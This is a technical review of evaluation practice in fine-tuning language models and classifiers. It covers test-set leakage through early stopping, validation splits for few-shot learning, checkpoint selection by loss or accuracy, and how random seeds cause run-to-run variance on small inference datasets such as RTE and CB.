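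*Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022) reports a similar test that included a fixed number of epochs, for programs that classify brief facial movements. It identifies eight articles whose public code probably uses the test data to decide when to stop training. When the researchers reran such methods, early stopping on the test data raised scores far above those from a fixed number of epochs. Early stopping on separate validation data gave almost the same scores as the fixed number, so nearly all the apparent benefit of early stopping came from using the test data.

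### When there are very few labelled examples

Separating the data is hardest when there are only a few dozen examples. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) studied ADAPET, a fine-tuning method that its developers had tested with 32 training examples per task. The developers had used the benchmark's much larger validation sets to choose among four checkpoints, after 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 updates, and among four values of another setting. Perez and colleagues made the same choices by cross-validation within the 32 examples, then trained on all 32 with the chosen settings.

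On RTE, this gave 68.7%, slightly worse than the 70.8% average over all 16 combinations. The combination with the highest validation score reached 76.7%. Results on the other tasks were similar, and Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated what models can learn from a few examples. But their 76.7% is also biased, because they used the same 277 pairs to choose the settings and to measure the result. If all 16 combinations were equally good, luck could account for up to nearly five of the roughly six points between the best score and the average.

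They recommend counting validation examples as data the method used. By that count, a model trained on 32 pairs and stopped using 277 validation pairs has used 309, and the fair comparison is with a model that could train on all 309. They also advise against reusing settings that someone else tuned on the same benchmark.

Zheng and colleagues compared six ways of dividing a small labelled set into training and validation data, with four runs each. They used a prompt-based fine-tuning method with 64 labelled examples per task, and chose the maximum number of updates and other settings by validation score. The table shows four of the six ways, with the rank correlation between validation and test scores. A high correlation means that settings which do well in validation also do well on the test set.

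| Way of splitting | Test score, RTE | Test score, seven-task average | Correlation, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation in four parts | 77.8 | 78.7 | 0.44 |
| Training on growing portions, validating on the next | 83.9 | 77.0 | 0.37 |
| Drawing training examples with replacement, validating on the rest | 78.0 | 77.6 | 0.67 |
| Repeated random halves | 79.4 | 79.0 | 0.72 |

Zheng and colleagues recommend repeatedly splitting the data into random halves. The correlation supports this more strongly than the test score does, since the average test score is only 0.3 points above that of cross-validation and two other methods did better on RTE. Each split leaves 32 examples for validation, compared with 16 in four-part cross-validation, so the ranking of settings is more reliable even though each model trains on fewer examples.

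They then used this procedure to retest published methods, this time with 32 examples. ADAPET and P-tuning both had reported scores of 76.5% on RTE, but in the new tests they scored 74.3% and 63.3%. Zheng and colleagues write that earlier evaluations generally overestimated performance on RTE, but in their own results, scores on that task fell for three methods and rose for three. On COPA, a task about causes and effects, scores fell for all six. Because the new evaluation differed from the old ones in several ways, these changes don't measure selection bias alone.

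### What the remedies cost on RTE

RTE is large enough to offer a real choice among the options in the table, which assumes 2,490 training pairs, 277 validation pairs and an accuracy of 70%. The last row is the official test, which is an option for anyone with few enough models to submit.

| Remedy | Pairs for training | Pairs for choosing | Pairs for testing | Sampling error of the test score | Training runs |
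|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the validation set | 2,490 | 138 | 139 | 3.9 points | 1 |
| Take a tenth of the training set | 2,241 | 249 | 277 | 2.8 points | 1 |
| Five-part cross-validation on the training set | 1,992, then 2,490 | 2,490 | 277 | 2.8 points | 6 |
| Fix the budget on another dataset | 2,490 | None | 277 | 2.8 points | 1, plus tuning elsewhere |
| Upload predictions to the benchmark | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | 0.8 points | 1 |

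**Halving the validation set** is common because it leaves the training data untouched. Zhang and colleagues did it, and Du and Nguyen (2023) followed them in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*. *NeuroAda* (2025) halves the smaller validation sets and sets aside 1,000 examples from the larger ones for choosing checkpoints. On RTE, halving makes both the choice of checkpoint and the final score noisier. Swapping the halves and averaging the two test scores recovers much of the lost precision without further training, as long as the program saved every checkpoint and the run did not end early. Papers that halve the set differently also test on different examples, so they should publish their split.

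**Taking validation data from the training set**, as Chen and colleagues did in their comparison of 12 tasks, keeps all 277 original validation pairs for testing but removes a tenth of the training data. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, cutting RTE to 1,000 training examples lowered mean accuracy after three epochs from 69.5% to 62.5%. If accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, losing a tenth lowers it by a little under one point. The experimenter can avoid this drop by following Prechelt's advice to use the held-out tenth only to choose the number of epochs and then retrain on all 2,490 pairs. Retraining leaves no validation data, but a training loss stuck near 0.69 would still show that the run had failed.

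*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes a more thorough version, which pools all the labelled pairs and splits them again for each of 30 repetitions. On RTE, each repetition has about 509 pairs for choosing and another 509 for testing, which leaves only about 1,750 different pairs for training. This design is better suited to comparing selection methods than to producing the most accurate model.

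**Cross-validation** uses every training pair to choose the epoch budget. The experimenter divides the training set into five parts, trains five models that each leave out one part, averages their validation scores for each candidate budget, and trains a final model on the whole set. The average covers 2,490 pairs, so its sampling error is about 0.9 points, compared with 2.9 for a separate validation set of 249. The six runs in the table cover only one candidate budget. Each budget needs its own learning-rate schedule, so properly comparing 3, 5, 10 and 20 epochs takes 20 runs before the final one. If cross-validation must also supply the test score, the whole search has to be repeated inside each outer round, as Cawley and Talbot recommend.

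**Fixing the training length on another dataset** uses no RTE labels and needs no validation set, but the best length may not transfer, since Zhang and colleagues found none that suited every task. A sample of 2,490 pairs from a larger inference dataset such as MNLI would at least match RTE's number of updates per epoch. Perez and colleagues point out that methods tuned on other datasets have used extra labelled data, so it is unfair to compare them with methods that had none.

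For most experiments on RTE, holding out a tenth of the training set to decide when to stop is the best compromise, because it reduces accuracy only a little and requires no extra runs. On CB, a tenth is only 25 examples, so each one changes the measured accuracy by four points. When Chen and colleagues used so few examples to decide when to stop, the F1 score of full fine-tuning varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 13.3 points. For CB, it is safer to use a fixed number of epochs chosen on another dataset, even if that number isn't quite right.

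## What the choice does to test accuracy

An experimenter who chooses checkpoints on one set of data and tests them on another can measure how much a selection rule raises or lowers accuracy on new examples. Chang and colleagues did this for larger models fine-tuned on a few thousand examples. Picking the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy worked about as well as keeping the last one, but picking the one with the lowest validation loss was worse by about three quarters of a point.

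### Three choices in 75 finished runs

The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Most runs used LoRA. Each training set had about 2,700 examples, either mathematics problems with worked solutions or commonsense questions. A typical run lasted three epochs, or about 250 updates with batches of 32, and a few configurations ran for about nine epochs. The learning rate rose briefly and then fell linearly. The program saved a checkpoint every 25 updates and another at the end, so each run had 10, 11 or 31 candidate checkpoints.

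This produced 75 runs in 24 configurations (combinations of model, task, training method and run length), usually with three seeds each. No run ended early, so the experiment compares ways to choose a checkpoint from a run of fixed length.

Chang and colleagues calculated each checkpoint's loss by averaging over every token of the reference answers to about 310 validation examples. They measured its accuracy by having it generate its own answers to the same examples and counting how many final answers were correct. They then scored the checkpoints chosen by each measure on separate test questions: 1,319 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset, 500 harder problems from MATH, or 4,000 commonsense questions.

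The checkpoint with the lowest loss scored 0.76 points below the last checkpoint on average, with a 95% interval from −1.32 to −0.22. The interval comes from resampling the 24 configurations 20,000 times and recomputing the average each time, so it shows how much the result depends on the particular models and tasks. In a slightly larger set of 81 runs, choosing the checkpoint by accuracy beat choosing it by loss by 0.74 points (0.38 to 1.14). Choosing by accuracy made no measurable difference compared with using the last checkpoint, at −0.01 points (−0.27 to 0.24).

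They also tried a rule that needs no labels. It finds the answer that most of the run's checkpoints give to each validation question, then keeps the checkpoint that gives these majority answers most often. This rule scored 0.90 points higher than choosing by loss, but its 0.14-point lead over the last checkpoint could be chance.

Choosing by loss also gave lower accuracy than using the last checkpoint when checkpoints were less frequent. When Chang and colleagues kept only every second, third or fourth checkpoint, the gaps were 0.84, 0.77 and 0.57 points. Similarly, in image experiments by Berta and colleagues, choosing by plain loss lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a point.

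Only the last checkpoint benefited from the full learning-rate decay, so the experiment supports keeping the last checkpoint of a completed schedule. It doesn't show that the last checkpoint would do as well with a constant learning rate or in a run planned for far too many epochs.

### How little there is to gain

The median accuracy gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points, but this includes checkpoints saved after only 25 updates. The gap that matters for a selection rule, between the best checkpoint and the last, averaged 0.97 points on the full test set. Even this figure is too high, because it comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores.

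The test on separate questions mentioned earlier shows how much choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates that score. Chang and colleagues split each run's test set in half 200 times, picked the checkpoint that did best on one half, and scored it on both. Its lead over the last checkpoint fell from 1.33 points on the half used for choosing to 0.05 on the other. The interval for that drop is 1.01 to 1.59 points, so luck explains nearly all of the apparent gain. The halves were not small; for GSM8K, each contained about 660 questions, more than twice as many as RTE's whole validation set.

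A rule that picks a checkpoint by accuracy therefore needs a lot of validation data just to match the last checkpoint. The next table shows this for 60 of the mathematics runs. Each number is the difference in test accuracy from the last checkpoint, in points.

| Validation examples | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 305–313 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by loss | −0.75 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
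| Chosen by accuracy | −0.31 | −0.26 | −0.17 | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| Chosen by majority answer | −0.14 | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.15 |

Choosing checkpoints by accuracy improved steadily with more validation examples, as one would expect if its errors came from noise, while choosing by loss hardly improved. Thirty-two worked solutions contain thousands of tokens, so the average loss is already fairly precise, and adding more examples leads to the same early checkpoint. In these runs, loss reaches its minimum at the wrong checkpoint, which a larger validation set can't fix.

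The averages hide large differences between configurations. Choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on the full validation set gave higher test accuracy than using the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 configurations, and lower test accuracy in the other 10.

### Two further tests

Most of these figures come from reanalysing runs that had already finished. Chang and colleagues therefore trained 12 new runs on the commonsense questions, in four configurations. They fixed the plan before training and chose the checkpoints before looking at any test results. The new runs had 1,024 validation questions and 4,000 test questions.

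They also repeated the mathematics analysis with a larger validation set of 1,024 distinct GSM8K questions. The original set contained several rewritten versions of some questions. The repeat analysis reused 12 existing runs, so it isn't an independent replication. The table again shows differences from the last checkpoint, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | Runs | Chosen by loss | Chosen by accuracy |
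|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, original validation set | 60 | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) |
| Commonsense, new runs | 12 | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| GSM8K, larger validation set | 12 | −0.10 (−0.97 to +1.36) | +0.35 (−0.36 to +1.34) |

The commonsense runs gave the same result as before, and they are the strongest evidence of the three because their plan was fixed in advance. With only 32 validation questions, choosing the checkpoint by accuracy gave a test accuracy 0.78 points below that of the last checkpoint, almost as large a drop as choosing by loss gave with 1,024 questions.

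The GSM8K result is unclear. Choosing by loss gave accuracy 0.10 points below the last checkpoint's, and the interval includes both a drop of almost a point and a gain of more than one. The larger validation set doesn't explain the small difference, because the difference was also −0.10 with 32 questions. More likely, choosing by loss happens to do less harm in these four configurations, or four are too few to tell.

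### An agent whose loss was lowest after one epoch

In some tasks, choosing by loss lowers accuracy much more. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes experiments with language-model agents, which take several actions in a row to complete a task. In one experiment, a three-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions from the HotpotQA dataset by searching Wikipedia. It learned by imitating a much larger model, which had answered 1,000 training questions between one and four times each.

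The researchers trained the model on each amount of data for 3, 5 and 7 epochs, and gave every run its own complete learning-rate schedule. After each epoch, they had the model answer 3,000 held-out questions. They measured validation loss on the larger model's answers to 818 other questions.

Of the 11 runs with a recorded loss curve, 10 had their lowest loss at the end of the first epoch, but all 11 had their highest accuracy at epoch 3 or later. Choosing the checkpoint by loss, or stopping when loss rose, would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for the four runs that lasted seven epochs.

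| Answers per training question | Epoch 1 | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4 | 52.1 (epoch 6) | 51.8 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 51.8 (epoch 4) | 50.9 |
| 3 | 48.6 | 52.6 (epoch 7) | 52.6 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 53.9 (epoch 7) | 53.9 |

The best epoch was chosen and its lead measured on the same 3,000 questions, so the lead is somewhat too large. But luck can't explain most of the lead. At an accuracy near 50%, the sampling error is about 0.9 points, so the best of seven equally good checkpoints would lead by 1.2 points at most.

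The learning rate matters more for interpreting the result. With one answer per question, an epoch took only 46 updates, and the learning rate in a seven-epoch run was still close to its peak after the first epoch. The schedule therefore made the first checkpoint a poor one. A run planned for a single epoch might have scored higher, but nobody trained one. The experiment does show that stopping a longer run at its lowest loss lowered its accuracy.

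These results also match what Chang and colleagues found about the last checkpoint. Across all 12 runs, including the one without a loss curve, the last checkpoint scored 0 to 1.2 points lower than the best, and 0.3 points lower on average. In a second task, where agents explored a simulated household, all 15 runs lasted 8 epochs and had their best checkpoint at epoch 5 or later.

Researchers had noticed the disagreement in large models several years earlier. Chang and colleagues cite the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, among the first reports that validation loss and the quality of generated text can diverge. They also cite the 2023 paper on LIMA, a model fine-tuned on a small set of carefully chosen examples. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* reports that perplexity on held-out text rose during LIMA's fine-tuning while its answers kept improving,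 so its developers chose checkpoints by other means on a small development set. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it ranks checkpoints exactly as loss does.

### Where loss does rank models correctly

Loss is a better guide to accuracy when the runs being compared are the same length. O'Neill and colleagues tested 224 one-epoch runs of two eight-billion-parameter models. They grouped the runs by model, dataset and training method, so runs within a group differed only in learning rate and batch size. An automated judge graded each trained model's answers to 200 test questions from its own task.

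Runs with a lower loss generally got better grades. The rank correlation between loss and grade ranged from −0.38 to −0.88 across the four combinations of model and training method, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a better grade. The correlation was negative in 14 of 16 separate comparisons. In the other two, the runs had nearly the same loss and the correlation was close to zero. The learning rates within each group differed by a factor of at least 30, so some runs were probably easy to tell apart by any measure.

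Models with lower loss did not always get higher grades when we compared model families. On some of the tasks, untuned Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size, but the judge gave the Llama models lower grades. Higher loss did not always mean lower grades either. In the longer runs described earlier, loss on the harder tasks had risen by 40% to 120% by the eighth epoch, but grades had not fallen.

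Growing overconfidence would explain this pattern. It has little time to build up in one epoch, so differences in loss between one-epoch runs mostly reflect how well the model has learned the task. Loss is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing a learning rate when the number of epochs is small and fixed, but it is less reliable for choosing the number of epochs.

O'Neill and colleagues revised every training answer until it passed the same judge that later graded the models. A model that imitates those answers closely will tend to score well with that judge, which may make loss appear to track performance more closely than it would with an independent measure.

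### Choosing afterwards or stopping the run

In all the comparisons so far, every run finished. When a measure also decides when to stop, there can be a second kind of error: the run may end before it reaches its best checkpoint. To separate the two errors, Apicella and colleagues trained every network to its planned end, then worked out where a patience of 20 epochs would have stopped it.

The experiments used small networks on 26 tabular datasets and ResNet-50, a larger image network, on two sets of photographs. Each run's shortfall is how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score anywhere in the run, as a percentage of that best score. The table covers networks trained with cross-entropy and shows the 95th percentile of this shortfall, which only one run in twenty exceeded, so it describes bad cases rather than typical ones. "Same score" means that the model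 was picked and judged by the same measure, either accuracy or macro-F1.

| Data and score | Full run, chosen by loss | Full run, chosen by same score | Patience of 20, loss | Patience of 20, same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, accuracy | 12.5% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 31.2% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| Images, accuracy | 18.3% | 1.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% |
| Images, macro-F1 | 21.0% | 2.1% | 21.0% | 2.1% |

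With the full run available, choosing by the score was better than choosing by loss in all four rows, and overwhelmingly better on images. With a patience of 20, choosing by the score was still much better on images but worse on the tabular data.

Apicella and colleagues can't tell whether the tabular runs stopped too soon or the rule selected a poor checkpoint from those available. Stopping too soon seems more likely, since selecting by the same scores worked well when the whole run was available. These networks trained at a constant learning rate for up to 20,000 epochs, so 20 epochs is a very short time to wait. The smallest datasets also left only about 135 examples for validation. Accuracy on so few examples can easily stay flat for 20 epochs while the network is slowly improving and its loss is still falling.

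On images, selecting the checkpoint by loss gave identical results with and without early stopping. Evidently the loss reached its minimum before early stopping with a patience of 20 ended training, so training further didn't change the selected checkpoint.

The researchers also tested C-Loss, a measure that levels off for badly wrong answers, so one confident mistake can't dominate the average. On images, it reduced the shortfall in accuracy from 18.3% to 1.6%, about as well as choosing by accuracy. This supports the earlier explanation that a few confident mistakes cause much of the rise in cross-entropy. But on tabular data, C-Loss was worse than both other measures when the run was complete (19.3%) and slightly better than both with early stopping (16.3%).

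Chang and colleagues cite this work as evidence for using loss with smaller classifiers, but the results support that only in some of the early-stopping cases. The results suggest using a patient rule to end the run and a different measure, accuracy, to pick the checkpoint. Apicella and colleagues mention this as future work but did not test it. When fine-tuning on a small dataset, the simplest way to get the same benefit is to let the run finish.

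### What test accuracy can miss

A rising loss can also signal a problem that the usual test doesn't measure. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems and compared its checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10. Perplexity on the test solutions was several times higher at epoch 10, but accuracy on GSM8K changed little, from 75.6% to 76.4%.

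The two checkpoints differed more on other tests. On six sets of mathematics and science questions unlike the training data, the epoch-3 model averaged 60.2% and the epoch-10 model 58.1%. The epoch-10 model scored lower on five of the six sets and higher on one. The researchers also added short, harmless openings to the GSM8K prompts, such as a statement that the problem would now be solved step by step. Across four such openings, the epoch-3 model averaged 74.1% and the epoch-10 model 72.4%.

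These differences of about two points come from one pair of checkpoints, and Ruan and colleagues don't show how much they would vary with another seed. But O'Neill and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. When they trained on 10,000 or 15,000 examples, going from one epoch to four lowered the model's score on general instructions in 10 of 12 cases, by 0.15 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who plans to use a model on varied inputs may therefore prefer an earlier checkpoint even if its test accuracy is no better. Testing both checkpoints on such inputs is the direct way to decide, since loss on the original validation set can't show how large the difference will be.

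Part of what Ruan and colleagues observed applies only to written solutions. A mathematics problem can have many correct solutions, but the reference shows only one. A model that solves the problem differently gives the reference a low probability, which raises perplexity, but still reaches the right answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, perplexity rose from 4.5 at epoch 2 to 40.5 at epoch 10, while accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.0%. A classifier has only one correct output per example, so its loss can't be high for this reason.

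### Checkpoints that will be combined

The best checkpoint to use alone may not be the best one to combine with others. Ranjan and colleagues studied averaging the weights of all the checkpoints in a run up to a given epoch, and averaging the outputs of several runs. On the version of CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, a single model did best at about epoch 5, but when they applied both methods together to eight runs, they got the fewest errors at about epoch 60.

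Their explanation is that what a model learns from wrong labels is less stable than what it learns from correct ones. The model changed its answer between epochs about twice as often for mislabeled training examples as for correctly labeled ones. Averaging the checkpoints cancels much of this fluctuation and keeps what they have in common.

One recommendation is to combine the models first and choose the epoch afterwards. On a set of satellite photographs, this lowered the test error by more than 3 points compared with choosing the best single models and then combining them. The curves for combined models were also much smoother, which makes the minimum easier to find. For someone who already trains several seeds on a small dataset, averaging the models' outputs requires no further training, but it means keeping later checkpoints that a rule for single models would have discarded.

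### What carries over to small inference datasets

None of these experiments compared choosing a checkpoint by loss, choosing it by accuracy and taking the last one on RTE or CB. The large-model results probably exaggerate how much choosing by loss would lower a small classifier's accuracy. In those experiments, loss measured how well the model predicted an answer written by someone else, while accuracy measured whether the model's own answer was right. In a classifier, both depend on the same few probabilities. Overconfidence can still make them disagree, but the other causes of disagreement are absent. In Dölek and Sadeghzadeh's Turkish BERT classifiers, for instance, the epochs chosen by loss and by accuracy were far apart, but macro-F1 was almost the same at both.

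Chen and colleagues' experiment on using the test examples for early stopping comes closest to a direct test, although they designed it for another purpose. When they kept the two halves of RTE's validation set apart, stopping on accuracy beat stopping on loss by only 0.4 points for full fine-tuning, which could easily be chance. Stopping on accuracy was also 1.5 points better for adapters and 0.2 points better for prefix tuning, but 0.1 points worse for LoRA.

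BitFit was the exception. Stopping on loss led by 4.0 points, and by 3.1 when Chen and colleagues stopped on the test half itself. BitFit changes few weights and may learn slowly, so accuracy on fewer than 140 pairs could stay flat for ten epochs while the model was still improving. That would be the same problem Apicella and colleagues had with tabular data. Because Chen and colleagues used a single split and didn't report the last checkpoint, their figures aren't enough to answer the question even for RTE.

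The case for the last checkpoint should carry over better, provided the run has learned the task and finished its schedule. In the successful 20-epoch runs of Mosbach and colleagues, accuracy on RTE did not decline with further training. Noise is also a stronger reason to use the last checkpoint when the dataset is small. Choosing checkpoints by accuracy on between 32 and 64 examples, about as many as CB has for validation, left the mathematics models of Chang and colleagues about 0.3 points below their last checkpoints. But those models could already do much of the task before fine-tuning, whereas BERT sometimes fails to learn RTE at all.

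A loss of accuracy like the 0.76 points that Chang and colleagues measured would also be very hard to see on these datasets. It amounts to about two pairs in RTE's validation set and less than half a pair in CB's, which is too small to detect in a single run.

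## Running several seeds on small inference datasets

A difference of two pairs on RTE is hard to distinguish from the variation between runs. Repeating a run with the same model, data and settings but a new random seed can change the accuracy by several points.

### What a seed controls

The seed fixes the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. It also fixes which parts of the network are switched off at each update by dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting. The pretrained weights are the same in every run.

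Small differences between runs grow because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. Two runs with different first batches have slightly different weights after one update, so they compute slightly different gradients at the next. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated an earlier experiment in which changing a single bit of the starting weights made runs disagree as much as changing every source of randomness. He got the same result, though it depended on the length of training.

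Using the same seed doesn't always reproduce a run, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, cite researchers who got identical results by fixing every source of randomness they could, but only on the same machine.

### 625 runs on RTE

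Dodge and colleagues measured how seeds affect the larger BERT. They used one seed for the output layer's starting weights and another for the data order. On each of three small datasets, they trained a model with every combination of 25 values of each seed, for a total of 625 runs per dataset. On SST, a larger set of sentences from film reviews, they used 15 values of each seed, for 225 runs. All runs lasted three epochs.

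The table shows standard deviations of the validation score, in points. The middle columns show the average spread among runs that shared their starting weights or their data order.

| Dataset | Training examples | All runs | Same starting weights | Same data order | Best run | Earlier published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 77.3 | 70.0 and 70.4 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 91.4 | 90.7 and 88.0 |
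| CoLA | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 and 60.6 |
| SST | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 95.1 | 92.5 and 93.2 |

Dodge and colleagues concluded that the starting weights and the data order contribute about equally to the variance in results. But on RTE, fixing the starting weights removes at most about 9% of the variance, and fixing the data order removes at most about 6%. Most of the variance depends on the combination of the two, as one would expect if any small difference can change the course of a run.

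They also compared the best and worst seeds of each kind and found significant differences on every dataset. These tests overstate the evidence, because 25 seeds form 300 pairs and the most extreme pair will often differ significantly by chance. Multiplying the RTE p-values by 300 to correct for this raises them to 0.08 for starting weights and 0.96 for data order, so neither is significant. The result for starting weights on MRPC would remain significant after the same correction.

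One set of starting weights ranked first on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST. If rankings were random, the chance that at least one set would reach the top three on all four datasets would be about 1 in 200. This is some evidence that good starting weights exist for two-label tasks, although the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the results. Seed numbers themselves have no such advantage. An early version of *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* tested the popular belief that 42 is a lucky seed and found no seed that was consistently best across 13 tasks.

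### The expected best score

The best run on RTE used the same model and training recipe as the earlier published results but scored about seven points higher. Dodge and colleagues showed how much such a score depends on the number of runs by calculating the expected best score for each number.

Suppose someone has trained $N$ models and sorted their validation scores from lowest to highest, $v_1 \le v_2 \le \dots \le v_N$. If we draw $x$ of these scores at random, allowing repeats, the expected value of the highest is

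$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } x] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^x - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^x\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that $v_i$ is the highest score drawn. For example, if five runs score 53, 66, 68, 70 and 72, the expected score of one run is their mean, 65.8. The expected best of two is 69.2, and the expected best of five is 71.2. Reporting the best of five runs instead of a single run therefore raises the expected score by more than five points, with no change to the method.

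On all four datasets, the expected best score was still rising at the largest number of runs. It was also higher, and varied less, with more frequent evaluation during each run, up to ten times per epoch. Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating often.

The smaller spread doesn't necessarily mean that the chosen models are more alike. If 30 checkpoints were equally good and their scores varied independently, the highest score would vary only about half as much from run to run as the score of any single checkpoint. Checkpoints from one run are far from independent, so the actual effect is weaker, but it still reduces the spread. Frequent evaluation can also improve the chosen model by saving a good checkpoint from a run that later gets worse. The curves don't show how much each effect contributes.

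### Luck on the test set and differences in true accuracy

One run can outscore another because its model is better or because its model happens to do well on the particular test examples. To separate these explanations, Jordan trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. After full-length training, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set. When he split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other, so their advantage barely carried over to new examples.

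The variance of measured accuracy has two parts. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run gets example $i$ right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, write the variance over runs on $n$ examples as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

The first sum comes from answers that change from run to run independently of one another. On a larger test set, these changes would mostly cancel out. The second sum is positive if a run that gets one example right is also more likely to get others right, as we would expect of a better model. Jordan proved that this second part, multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar examples.

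He applied this to both sizes of BERT, fine-tuning each 1,000 times on MRPC. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | In true accuracy | From the limited test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 | 0.83 |

The limited test set adds about the same amount of noise to both models' scores, so almost all of BERT-large's extra spread comes from differences in true accuracy between runs. Picking the best of many runs therefore helps for BERT-large, because it avoids runs that really are worse. It is nearly useless for BERT-base, where the top 15% of runs on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set.

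With two labels, we can calculate the noise from a limited test set without training 1,000 models. Two runs disagree on an example exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If two runs disagree on a share $d$ of the examples on average, the first sum in the formula equals

$$\frac{d}{2n}$$

As a shortcut, Jordan replaces $d$ with the error rate, since the two are about equal for many networks. At 70% accuracy on RTE's 277 validation pairs, this gives a standard deviation of 2.3 points. That estimate is probably too high for fine-tuned models, which start from the same pretrained weights and share many mistakes. Du and Nguyen fine-tuned BERT-large on RTE with ten seeds. Their mean accuracy was 71.3%, but two runs disagreed on only 13.8% of the pairs, about half the error rate. Using that disagreement rate as $d$ lowers the standard deviation on 277 pairs to about 1.6 points.

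If several hundred successful runs were all equally good, the highest score would still be about three standard deviations, or nearly five points, above their average. The run with the record score of 77.3% could therefore have a true accuracy of 72% or 73%. That estimate would be lower still if each run's score came from its best checkpoint.

### How much of the spread came from failed runs

The standard deviation of 6.9 points on RTE is a poor measure of how much scores varied among runs that learned the task. In the experiment by Dodge and colleagues, the scores formed two clusters, one near the 53% that a model gets by always giving the same answer. If one run in five scored 53% and all the others scored exactly 70%, the standard deviation would be 6.8 points. On MRPC, RTE and CoLA, the researchers could often recognize weak runs within the first epoch. SST is much larger, and its scores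 hardly varied.

Failed runs became much rarer once researchers used bias correction in the optimizer and trained for more updates. Du and Nguyen trained for five epochs with bias correction, and their standard deviation on RTE was 1.8 points. Their variance was about 7% of what Dodge and colleagues had found. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different validation pairs and ways of choosing checkpoints, but the drop is far too large for those differences to explain.

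The remaining spread may be almost entirely noise. Du and Nguyen tested on half of RTE's validation set, or about 139 sentence pairs. Given how often their runs disagreed, independent mistakes alone would give a standard deviation of 2.2 points, slightly more than they measured. Their ten runs show no sign of real differences in accuracy, though ten is too few to rule them out.

Runs start failing again when the settings are unsuitable. In another experiment, Du and Nguyen raised the peak learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 for BERT and to 0.00003 for RoBERTa, and between 9 and 13 of every 20 runs failed.

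The final version of *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, published in December 2025, seems to contain an accidental example. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa-large and trained Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA, using ten seeds for each task. RTE appears twice because it belongs to both GLUE and SuperGLUE. The last column shows the share of examples on which two runs give the same answer, averaged over all 45 pairs of runs.

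| Model and task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, RTE in GLUE | 85.0% | 1.5 points | 91.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, RTE in SuperGLUE | 72.9% | 16.7 | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, CB | 94.6% | 4.0 | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RTE in GLUE | 85.9% | 3.3 | 88.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RTE in SuperGLUE | 68.7% | 2.8 | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, CB | 73.9% | 2.0 | 89.8% |

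Failed runs explain the large spread on SuperGLUE's RTE better than the small training sets and difficult tasks that the paper suggests as reasons. RTE is the same task in GLUE, where the spread was only 1.5 points. If four of the ten runs scored 53% and the other six scored 86%, the mean would be 72.8% and the standard deviation 16.2 points, close to the published figures.

The earlier, five-seed version of the paper supports this explanation. Recall (the share of positive pairs that the model finds) had a standard deviation of 38 points on SuperGLUE's RTE. A model that always gives the same answer has a recall of either 0% or 100%, so a few such models would produce a spread of that size. That version also lists twice the learning rate for SuperGLUE's RTE as for GLUE's.

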